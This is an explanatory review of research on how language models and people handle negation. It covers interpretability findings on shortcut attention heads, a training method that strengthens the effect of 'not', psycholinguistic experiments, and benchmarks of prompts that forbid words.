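Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by using sentences in which a negation is natural, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They tested six base models, which have learned only to continue text, each with about 7 billion parameters. Their 648 polarity pairs came from 162 questions, each worded in four ways. They compared how strongly the model favoured two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog", instead of asking it for an answer.

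A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The difference between two logits determines how many times more probable one token is than the other. If ℓ_P(a) is the logit of word *a* after prompt *P*, the logit difference between words *a* and *b* is

Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b).

Let P₊ be the affirmative prompt and P₋ the negated one. The correct word is y₊ for the affirmative prompt (here "frog") and y₋ for the negated one (here "dog"). The researchers measured two things:

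- negative accuracy, the share of pairs in which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > 0, meaning that the model prefers "dog" after the negated prompt; and
- sensitivity, the share of pairs in which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > Δ(P₊; y₋, y₊), meaning that the negated prompt moves the model's preference towards "dog", even if "frog" stays ahead.

The invented numbers below show how a model can pass one test and fail the other.

| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
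|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Negated | 7 | 6 | −1 |

After the affirmative prompt, "frog" is about 150 times as probable as "dog" (e⁵). After the negated prompt, it is less than three times as probable (e¹). The negation shifts the probabilities a long way in the right direction, so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but it also counts as an error because "frog" is still more probable than "dog".

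The actual results followed this pattern. The last column comes from an experiment in which the researchers switched off part of the model.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with later attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
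| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Negative accuracy was close to chance (50%), but sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negation moved preferences the right way, was at least 95%. A model that missed the word "not" could not produce such high sensitivity. The choice of words does not explain these results. When the researchers averaged over several suitable answers for each prompt, negative accuracy rose only to between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity stayed above 95%.

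A model can easily pass a test of sensitivity because a shift of any size counts. Adding "not" might make a model less sure that the next word is "frog", which would narrow the gap between "frog" and "dog" even if the model didn't understand "not". Zhou and colleagues compared the average shift with the shifts for randomly chosen pairs of words and found that chance could not explain it. But two random words are unlikely to start as far apart in probability as "frog" and "dog", so the comparison doesn't rule out a general loss of certainty.

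### Shortcuts in the later layers

The stronger evidence comes from examining the models' internals. A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier words to later ones, and a network of artificial neurons then processes the information at each position. The state at the last position after the final layer determines the next word.

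Zhou and colleagues first tested whether the models' internal state at the negated word, such as "amphibian", carries information about the "not". By the fourth layer, a simple statistical classifier could tell almost perfectly from that state whether the prompt was negated. The models therefore carry the information early on, although this alone doesn't show that they use it.

To find out what happens to the information, the researchers disabled the attention heads in different layers by letting the last position draw only on itself and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. In Llama 3.1, disabling the heads around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so the model needs those heads to handle "not". Disabling the heads around layer 17 raised accuracy, so those heads were making the errors worse.

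The researchers call the harmful components shortcut attention heads. A shortcut produces an answer from word associations without using the full meaning of the sentence. Because "frog" is associated with "amphibian", these heads promote "amphibian" whether or not the sentence contains "not". When the researchers disabled all the heads from layer 17 onwards, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models also improved, with almost no loss of accuracy on affirmative prompts.

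The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For each model, Zhou and colleagues tried every starting layer and reported the best result, using the same sentences to choose the layer and measure the gain. This makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. About a third of the negated prompts still produced the wrong preference, so shortcut heads explain some of the errors but probably not all.

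Models seem to pick up these shortcuts early in training. The researchers tested copies of OLMo 2 that its developers had released from different stages of training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. The model was sensitive to negation from early on, which suggests that the problem was the growing strength of associations such as that between "amphibian" and "frog".

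### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

A model might interpret "not a gas" in two ways. It could build a representation of the whole phrase, which makes words such as "solid" more probable. Or it could represent substances in general and suppress the gases. Zhou and colleagues call these construction and suppression, and found evidence of both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

Researchers translated the output of the attention heads in the middle layers into the words it made more or less probable. For "not a gas", the heads promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", they promoted "America". In more than 80% of examples of the form "not Y", at least one of the ten most promoted words in some layer was related to "not Y". In just over 30%, at least one of the most suppressed words was related to Y. The researchers concluded that the models rely more on constructing a meaning for "not Y" than on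 suppressing Y.

This count is generous because a single relevant word in any of nine layers is enough. Another language model classified which words were relevant, and it accepted "remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable", for instance. The percentages measure how often each process left a recognizable trace, not how much it contributed to the answer. There is good evidence that construction happens, but weaker evidence that it matters more than suppression.

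Working mainly with Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues describe a cruder process. When "not" appears in the question about Spain, the heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to the word "Spain". Other heads strengthen the idea that the answer should be a city, and certain neurons promote a specific city, such as Paris. Those neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. On this account, the model never identifies the answer it has to exclude, but its output is usually acceptable because the original answer has been weakened and another promoted.

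The same changes took place when the model failed, but they were smaller. One attention head gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original questions. In negated questions, this fell to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated it. The researchers then artificially strengthened the changes that "not" had caused in 606 of the failures. The model stopped repeating its answer in 42% of them, whereas strengthening randomly chosen components had almost no effect. In these cases, the model had registered "not", but the word's effect was too weak to change the answer.

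The two teams therefore explain the errors differently. According to Zhou and colleagues, the process for handling negation works, but a separate process based on associations overrides it. According to Yoon and colleagues, the process for handling negation is itself unreliable, because it is often too weak and sometimes promotes the answer it should exclude.

The difference may lie partly in the materials. "Not a gas" leaves two obvious possibilities, solids and liquids, which give a model something definite to represent, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. Because none of those cities stands out, a model might default to a city it already tends to produce. Oaksford makes a similar distinction for people, who find it easier to say what "not an even number" leaves open than what "not a 3" does. The models also differed, since Yoon and colleagues studied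 instruction-tuned models and Zhou and colleagues studied base models.

The teams might also be describing the same components in different terms. Heads that retrieve "Madrid" from "Spain" despite the "not" would be shortcut heads in Zhou and colleagues' sense. But such heads can't fully explain the failures in Gemma 3 12B. When Yoon and colleagues blocked the information that five of them took from the relevant words, the model still repeated its answer in 95% of the failures. Those heads also gave no more support to the original answer in failures than in successes. Confidence and repetition are linked, but the cause is still unclear.

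How far the details apply to other models is also uncertain. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting the average change that "not" causes at the last position restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The same subtraction had much weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

### Training that strengthens the effect of "not"

If "not" pushes a model in the right direction but not far enough, training could exaggerate the push. This is the idea behind Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), the method that Yoon and colleagues developed. They measure how "not" changes the model's logits, then multiply the change by a factor β:

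target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits).

The factor is the smallest number from 1 to 20 that puts another answer ahead of the original by the same margin the original previously had over the second-place answer. The model then trains on these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without a negation.

Suppose that "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 4 for the original question, and that adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7. "Madrid" is still ahead, so the model repeats it. The negation has lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 3. "Madrid" originally led by 6, so "Paris" must now lead by 6, which requires multiplying both changes by a β of 2.4. The targets are then 5.2 for "Madrid" and 11.2 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at only 7 and "not" had changed the logits by the same amounts, a β of 1.2 would have been enough.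 The method therefore applies a stronger correction to confident answers, which models repeat most often.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of general-knowledge questions from one of the six collections. On new questions from that collection, the share of answers that changed rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five collections, which included questions about images and invented people, the share rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

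The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer. Unlikelihood training makes the original answer less probable, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original. "Variety" is 100% minus the share of replies taken up by the most common answer of each type, and "general ability" is the average score on four unrelated tests.

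| Method | Changed answers, same collection | Changed answers, other collections | Right kind of answer, other collections | Variety, other collections | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% | 78% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% | 77% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% | 78% |
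| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% | 77% |

All four methods stopped most of the repetition, but the alternatives had serious side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, almost half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock replies. On its training collection, variety fell from 91% to 8%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the replies of a typical type. When that stock reply was also the original answer, the model changed its answer in 19% of cases, down from 34%.

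ALiT reduced variety by about four percentage points and had little effect on general ability. How well it deals with negation bias is less clear. Yoon and colleagues report that it raised the share of changed answers to 67% when the original was not the favourite reply and to 40% when it was. But both figures are lower than the overall rates of 85% and 97%, which is impossible if they describe the same answers.

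ALiT's success also supports the view that models register "not". The method gives the model no information about which alternatives are suitable. It only amplifies the model's own reaction, and the resulting answers are nearly always of the right kind, so that reaction must already have favoured suitable answers. However, the researchers trained only one model this way, and they tested it on questions that ask for a different answer, not on instructions such as a ban on a particular word.

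### Repeating an answer and choosing a named word

Most of these errors are not matching bias in the strict sense, because "Madrid" does not appear in "What is not the capital of Spain?". The model retrieves it from memory because it is associated with the words that do appear. The same is true of "frog" in the sentence about amphibians. These errors and matching bias could still have a common source, since some of the models that Abe and colleagues tested matched cards to the rule by meaning as well as by shared words.

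Another experiment by Kassner and Schütze is closer to a test of matching bias. They placed a misleading word before sentences that BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can", for example, BERT continued with "talk". In the largest set of sentences, a plausible wrong word reduced accuracy from 100% to 40%, while a randomly chosen one reduced it only to 78%. The plausible word still reduced accuracy to 59% when 20 neutral sentences separated it from the sentence to be completed. Mentioning a word thus made BERT more likely to choose it, which is the tendency the matching indices measure. But these sentences contained no negation, and BERT is far smaller and older than the models that have been given the card test.

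A weak response to "not" can't fully explain matching on the cards either, because models also match when the rule has no "not". Gemma-3-27B, for example, strongly preferred the 3 card on descriptive rules of the form "If A then 3". When the antecedent contained "not", the same model switched to preferring the unnamed letter card, so it clearly registered the word there.

It is harder to tell whether the model registered "not" in the consequent. A model that registers the negation in "If A then not 3" should choose the 3 more often, but Gemma-3-27B already chose it so often without the "not" that there was little room for an increase. If adding "not" raised the logit of the 3 relative to that of the 4, the model would have registered the word even though it picked the same card both times.

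## Whether people and models make the error for the same reason

People and language models make some of the same errors with negation, but the evidence that these errors share a cause is weak. In both, an association between words can compete with the effect of "not". However, the association and the negation seem to take effect in a different order in models than in many of the experiments on people. Psychologists also still disagree about what causes matching bias in people.

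Psychologists have also studied "not" in much simpler tasks than the four cards, which makes it easier to see when the word takes effect.

### Checking a sentence against a picture

In 1972, Herbert Clark and William Chase timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" was true of a picture. According to Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the task, people responded faster to "star is above plus" than to "star is not above plus". Clark and Chase argued that people compare the sentence with the picture in a series of mental steps, each adding to the response time.

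On this account, people first check the part of the sentence that "not" applies to ("star is above plus"), then reverse the answer. Suppose that the basic task takes time *t*, a mismatch between that part and the picture adds *m*, and a negation adds *n*. The predictions are:

| Sentence | Symbol on top | Correct answer | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | Star | True | *t* |
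| Star is above plus | Plus | False | *t* + *m* |
| Star isn't above plus | Star | False | *t* + *n* |
| Star isn't above plus | Plus | True | *t* + *n* + *m* |

True negated sentences should therefore take longest. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, describe this pattern as common. It also appears when people aren't asked to judge truth. In an experiment described in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, people only had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the two objects in the picture, and they still responded faster when a negated sentence was false than when it was true.

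People can avoid the extra step if they have time to prepare. In 1975, Barbara Tversky presented the sentence five seconds before the picture, and people judged true negated sentences as quickly as true affirmative ones. They had presumably used the delay to work out that the plus must be on top.

### Brain responses to "not"

Fischler and colleagues looked for the two steps in the brain's electrical activity, which they recorded from the scalp while people judged sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". They measured the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

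The N400 was larger when an affirmative sentence was false ("A sparrow is a vehicle") and when a negated sentence was true ("A sparrow is not a vehicle"). This early response therefore reflected whether the two nouns belonged together, regardless of whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people process "not" only after understanding the statement it negates.

*Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues, 2008) suggests how long people take to process negation. Participants saw a picture 250 or 1,500 milliseconds after a sentence. With the short delay, the N400 depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, and negation had an effect only later. With the long delay, negation already affected the N400.

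But "A sparrow is not a vehicle" is an odd sentence, because nobody would think a sparrow was one. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that this oddness had caused the delay. They compared natural negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with trivial ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Students rated the naturalness of the true negated sentences from 1 to 5, giving the natural ones an average of 3.90 and the trivial ones 1.93.

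Another 24 students then read the sentences one word at a time, without having to judge them. In natural negated sentences, the N400 was larger for words that made the sentence false ("isn't very safe") than for words that made it true, just as in affirmative sentences. In trivial negated sentences, the two kinds of words produced similar responses. So people can use "not" almost immediately when there is a good reason to include it.

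Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that people may still process negation in two stages in some circumstances, and suggest that strong associations, such as that between "robin" and "bird", may have dominated the response in earlier experiments. In a later study, *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words. Learning what a word does not mean is very helpful in this task, but the N400 was still insensitive to "not".

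### When people forget the "not"

How well people remember a negation depends on whether it has a ready opposite. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compared two ways people might store a negation. They could store "not guilty" as "innocent", or they could store "guilty" with a mental tag meaning "not", which they could later forget.

In one experiment, 51 students read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person", then judged whether a behaviour fitted the description. After allowing for reading time, they were faster to reject behaviour that contradicted the description (neatly folded clothes) than to accept behaviour that fitted it (forgetting where the car keys were). The analysis included only correct answers, so tidy behaviour came to mind more easily even when the students had understood the "not".

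The second experiment separated traits with an obvious opposite, such as warm and cold, from traits without one, such as responsible. When a trait had an obvious opposite, students were faster to recognize behaviour that fitted the negated description, but the earlier pattern returned when it had none. After a five-minute distraction, the students had to write down the original descriptions. The table shows what they wrote for the negated ones, with "not warm" and "not responsible" as examples.

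| What people remembered | Opposite available | No ready opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The negation ("not warm", "not responsible") | 70% | 62% |
| The opposite ("cold") | 13% | 0% |
| The trait without "not" ("warm", "responsible") | 14% | 38% |
| The negated opposite ("not cold") | 3% | 0% |

For some students, a red background marked negation instead of the word "not". The difference was larger among students who saw the word. They dropped the "not" from 45% of negations that had no ready opposite and from 10% of those that had one.

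Merely mentioning something can also lead people to remember it as present. Maciuszek, Polak and Sekulak (2019), in *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, played 168 people a description of a house that said some objects were present and others absent, and left others out. A week later, people who heard plain negations ("there are no chairs") recalled 2.93 of the 6 absent objects as present, compared with 2.15 of the 6 unmentioned ones. People who instead heard wishes or plans ("I would prefer if there were a playroom") recalled almost as many absent objects as present (2.88). Maciuszek and colleagues suggest that people remember the object but forget what the speaker said about it.

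This looks like matching, since naming an item makes people more likely to choose it whether or not it is negated. But forgetting can't be the usual cause of matching in the card task, because the rule normally stays in view. A language model also has the rule in its prompt when it answers.

### The case for a common cause

Models learn from text that people wrote, so people and models may pick up the same habits from how people use "not". Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that people normally use negation to reject something that could plausibly have been true. A sentence containing "not X" therefore usually appears in a discussion of X, and the words that follow it are often related to X. A model trained to predict such text would tend to favour those words. Evans's "not" heuristic describes a similar habit in people. The experiments on models did not test whether the models acquired the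 habit this way.

Strong associations also seem to weaken the effect of "not" in both people and models. Open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been confident of it, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg use strong associations to help explain why early brain responses sometimes did not reflect negation. In the card task, Gemma-3-27B, like people, switched to preferring the unnamed letter card when the antecedent contained "not". This shared detail is more informative than a shared error alone, because there are only a few ways to go wrong with four cards.

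Similar errors can have different causes. On affirmative rules, for example, matching and confirming lead to the same answers. Models could reproduce human errors simply because their training text contains them, which would give the errors a common origin but not a common process.

The argument also depends on which theory of human matching is right, and more experiments on models can't settle that. If Evans is right that the named item draws attention first, human matching has something in common with the shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues found in models. But if Stahl and colleagues are right, many people who match have taken account of every "not" and used it to decide what to test. A model that chose the same cards because "not" had too little effect would be making a different error.

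### How the process may differ

Yoon and colleagues argue that people and models handle negation in opposite ways. On their account, someone asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" thinks of Madrid and rules it out, whereas a model weakens "Madrid" and promotes a substitute without identifying what it has to exclude.

There is fairly good evidence that the model does not use the original answer to decide what to exclude. In one of the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, the change caused by "not" pointed in much the same direction for different questions, with an average cosine similarity to the mean change of 0.85 (1 means an identical direction). If the model were using the original answer, the change should depend more on what that answer was.

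The evidence about people is weaker, because Yoon and colleagues tested no people and based their account on three earlier studies. Fischler and colleagues' results fit that account. Mayo and colleagues' results fit it only when the negated word has no ready opposite. When it has one, people seem to think of the opposite directly. Nieuwland and Kuperberg designed their experiment to challenge the idea that people must first process the meaning without the negation. Mayo and colleagues also cite a 1989 study by Maryellen MacDonald and Marcel Just, which suggests that "not" makes the negated concept less active in people's minds. That is closer to how a model weakens "Madrid". The contrast therefore describes how people handle only some negations.

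The order of processing may be a more important difference. In the experiments by Fischler and colleagues and by Lüdtke and colleagues, people responded to the association first and to "not" later. In Llama 3.1, the attention heads most important for handling "not" came in earlier layers, and their effect was partly undone by later heads that promoted associated words. However, a layer is not equivalent to a moment of human thought, and people showed no delay in responding to "not" with Nieuwland and Kuperberg's natural sentences.

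People, including Tversky's participants, can also stop and reconsider a difficult "not", but a model that answers directly can't, because it has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Written reasoning gives the model more computation and a chance to correct itself, which may be why reasoning training reduced repeated answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

When a model writes out its steps, the process resembles human reconsideration only in part. Someone who has read "Star isn't above plus" can picture the plus on top and stop thinking about the sentence. A model usually keeps drawing on the original words, and its written reasoning may repeat them. This could help explain why asking models to write out their steps reduced matching in some and increased it in others, though nobody has shown that repeated words were the cause. More thinking doesn't always help people either,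 since Nakamura and Kawaguchi's students matched even without time pressure.

### A memory test for people and models

Researchers have compared people and models directly on a different effect of negation, called negation-induced forgetting, in which answering "no" to a question about something makes people more likely to forget it. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) first demonstrated the effect. In one example, people watched someone drink white wine. Those who later answered "no" when asked if the wine was red were more likely to forget the wine altogether than those who answered "yes" when asked if it was white.

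In *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025) adapted a 2023 version of the experiment by Anqi Zang and colleagues. Each model read a 62-sentence story about two students, Montse and Jordi, then answered "yes" or "no" to 22 statements about it. For example, the story said that Montse studied psychology and Jordi studied informatics, so the correct response to "The person who is an informatics student is Montse" was "no". The models then had to recall as much of the story as they could, usually after an unrelated coding task.

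| Who took the test | Correct "yes" answers | Correct "no" answers | More forgetting after "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Zang and colleagues) | 87% | 85% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-3.5, 40 conversations | 75% | 83% | Yes (*p* = 0.03) |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 conversations | 93% | 95% | Borderline (*p* = 0.058) |
| Llama 3 70B, 100 conversations | 94% | 95% | No (*p* = 0.92) |

Only the oldest and least accurate model clearly showed the human effect. Capuano and colleagues point out that the other two forgot very little, which left little room for a difference. All three are far behind current models, so the results don't show whether the effect persists in newer ones.

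Even a clear effect in every model would not show that people and models make the error for the same reason. The people had to recall the story, whereas each model presumably still had it in the conversation. Apparent forgetting in a model may therefore be a tendency to leave certain details out of a summary. Negation-induced forgetting also differs from matching, because it makes people less likely to mention something, while matching makes them more likely to choose it.

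### Printing "not" on the cards for both

A better test would change the card task in the same way for people and models, then compare how much the change reduced matching. Explicit negation on the cards is a good candidate because Stahl and colleagues have already measured its effect on people. The comparison could use the share of the bias that remains:

remaining share = matching index with explicit cards / matching index with implicit cards.

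For the number cards, people's remaining share is about 0.6 when calculated from the published indices and 0.5 from the card counts. If models match for the same reason as people, the models' remaining share should be similar.

A value near 0 would suggest a different cause, such as the model looking for the named item, which appears on both number cards when the wording is explicit. A value near 1 would suggest that the wording of the cards hardly matters and that the bias comes from how the model handles the rule.

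The test would work only with models that match clearly on implicit cards, because dividing by an index close to zero gives a meaningless result. It would also need many problems. If a model's index fell from 0.40 to 0.24, its remaining share would be 0.60, and about 1,600 independent problems for each kind of card would give a margin of error of roughly ±0.15. The human figure is uncertain too, so only a large difference between people and models would be convincing.

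Even if explicit cards reduced matching by a similar share in people and models, this could be a coincidence. Researchers could also test models on rules about vowels and even numbers, for which matching disappeared in people. If both results were similar in people and models, a common cause would be much more plausible.

The difference Yoon and colleagues propose between people and models needs a separate test, in which people answer negated questions under time pressure. If people use the answer to the question without the "not" to decide what to exclude, they should make fewer errors when they know that answer well. If they repeat well-known answers more often, as models do, the proposed difference would largely disappear. The questions would have to sound natural so that people didn't take the "not" for a mistake.

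## What follows for instructions that say what not to do

Researchers call an instruction that says what not to do, such as "do not use the word X", a negative constraint. Language models follow many simple negative constraints almost perfectly, but they fail much more often when the forbidden thing is what they would otherwise have produced.

One possible explanation is that the model responds to the words of an instruction and not to its structure. Another is that the model interprets the prohibition correctly, but the prohibition is sometimes too weak to overcome a habit. If the first is right, a change of wording should affect the model's response even when the requirement stays the same and no strong habit opposes it. If the second is right, models should fail most where the habit is strongest.

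### Banning the word a model would have used

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how failures depend on habit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Rana used 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, such as "The capital of France is ___". A fifth were idioms, a fifth were facts, and the rest were everyday knowledge, creative or surreal prompts. Rana added an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer" to each prompt and collected 16 answers to each, 40,000 in all.

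Rana also measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. The higher P₀ was, the more often the model gave the word when told not to.

| Probability of the word without the ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

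A formula summarizes the trend:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the probability of a violation, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a word with a P₀ of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 0.06, compared with roughly 0.1 for a model that ignored the ban. For a word with a P₀ of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 0.39, compared with roughly 0.9. The ban therefore prevents more than half of the uses of a very likely word, which it could not do if the model missed the "not". But the formula describes averages, and prompts with the same P₀ varied widely.

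One popular explanation for the failures is that a ban draws the model's attention to the word it names. When the model was about to answer, it did pay more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures. But it also did so in 93% of successes, so this can't be what makes a ban fail. (The first version of the paper had not measured how often successes showed the same pattern.)

Whether the ban raised the word's probability distinguishes failures from successes better. It did so in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The model failed on 41% of the prompts where the ban had this effect and on 22% of the others. These cases resemble matching, because naming the word made the model more likely to choose it, but they make up only about 16% of all prompts. The comparison is also slightly circular, since Rana defined a failure as a prompt on which the model's top answer contained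 the banned word, and a word whose probability has risen is more likely to be in the top answer.

In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the word out. In the remaining third, the ban made little difference. Most failures therefore fit the idea that the ban was too weak better than the idea that naming a word makes it more likely to appear.

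The difference between success and failure appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the networks of artificial neurons made the banned word more likely, while the attention heads, on balance, made it less likely. In failures, the first effect was stronger and the second weaker. Zhou and colleagues also traced failures to later layers, but attributed them to shortcut attention heads.

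Many of Rana's prompts leave the model without a good answer. If a prompt bans the word "Paris" but asks a question whose only correct one-word answer is "Paris", the model must either break the ban or answer badly. Some violations may therefore reflect that conflict rather than a general difficulty with prohibitions.

### Whether naming a word backfires

People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word and then continued with as many as 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers measured how probable the banned word was after that text.

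They report rebound immediately after the ban in most of the models. The rebound was strongest when the added text was about the same topic, and weakest when that text repeated what had come before. Gpt-oss-20b showed little or no rebound.

However, the main measure compares a recent ban with the same ban followed by a lot of other text. A word is often more probable simply because it appeared recently. To show that the ban itself makes the word more probable, the researchers would need to compare the ban with a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

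*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal state under three kinds of prompt. Recovery was easiest when the prompt mentioned the concept, harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the concept was absent. A few attention heads showed the opposite order for mention and suppression. Telling a model to suppress a concept thus seems to undo only part of the effect of naming it.

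Prompt writers have to weigh the drawbacks of naming a banned word against those of leaving it out. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison from the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of the related words on a list. They gave two open models 194 Italian cards and counted any use of a forbidden word or a form of it as a violation.

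Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt left them out, and in 91% when the prompt named them. Naming the words raised gpt-oss-20b's rate from 25% to 72% with reasoning turned off, and the rate reached 97% with reasoning on. Steering Gemma away from the forbidden concepts by altering its internal state, without naming the words in the prompt, achieved only about 56%.

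Naming the words therefore helped far more than it hurt. Rana's failure rates were probably higher because the model often had only one good answer, which the prompt had banned, while a Taboo player can describe a word in many ways.

### Prohibitions in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks also give little support to the idea that models are generally bad at following prohibitions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 36 kinds of constraint. Each prompt contained between 1 and 12 constraints, and fixed programs checked every answer. The table shows some of the results.

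| Instruction | Kept when it was the only constraint | Kept across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Do not use digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Write a given number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Do not use a given letter | 47% | 51% |

Models followed the ban on a word more reliably than any of the other 35 constraints, including the instruction to include certain words. The ban on a letter was much harder to follow, probably because models handle text as tokens, which usually contain several letters. In 210 of the failures, a model broke the letter ban by restating it.

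Vasileva also gave the models pairs of contradictory instructions. When one instruction banned digits and the other required numbers with a certain sum, the models followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. But when they had to avoid a letter and also include a word that contained it, they included the word 73% of the time and never followed the ban. So a prohibition is not always the weaker of two conflicting instructions.

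These scores don't contradict Rana's. A model writing an essay on renewable energy has many ways to avoid a banned word, and it may not have been likely to use the word anyway. A high score on banned words mainly shows that models can follow a ban when avoiding the word is easy.

A bigger practical problem is the number of instructions. With eight constraints in a prompt, models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, the best model tested, met every constraint in fewer than half of the prompts once there were seven. *ComplexIF* (2026) found a similar weakness in multi-turn conversations. On average, models satisfied 37.5% of the individual constraints that a program could check, but 90.6% of broader requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope. Because that benchmark covers instructions of all kinds, it shows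 how unreliable long sets of instructions are but doesn't isolate the effect of negation.

### The same requirement in different words

The best evidence for shallow reading comes from experiments that change only the wording of a requirement. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 short questions. One experiment required the answer to contain a certain keyword exactly once, and expressed this as a positive instruction, as a negated one and as an instruction to avoid anything else. The table shows how often six models complied.

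| Model | Positive wording | Negated wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 80% | 38% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 12% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 30% | 8% |

Across these models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% with the positive wording to 59% with "avoid", while repeated use of the keyword remained rare. The models seem to have applied "avoid" to the keyword, although the instruction required them to use it. This reading is shallow, but it is the opposite of matching, which would lead a model to overuse a named word. The two Claude models did not make this mistake.

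Other features of the wording also mattered. In another experiment, answers had to have an exact number of words. Nine models complied 55% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 34% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", and 37% of the time with a positive sentence that put the number at the end. Sentence structure could therefore explain most of the apparent drop in compliance with "avoid". "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", which contains two negative words, worked as well as the simple positive instruction.

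Zhan and colleagues also found that "avoid" gave the best results when the answer had to follow a strict data format, with 21% compliance compared with 13% for the positive wording. That reversal comes entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%, while the average of the other five models hardly changed. These results don't support a reliable rule that negative wording is worse or better, and a prompt that works for one model needs to be retested on another.

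### Robots that act on the excluded object

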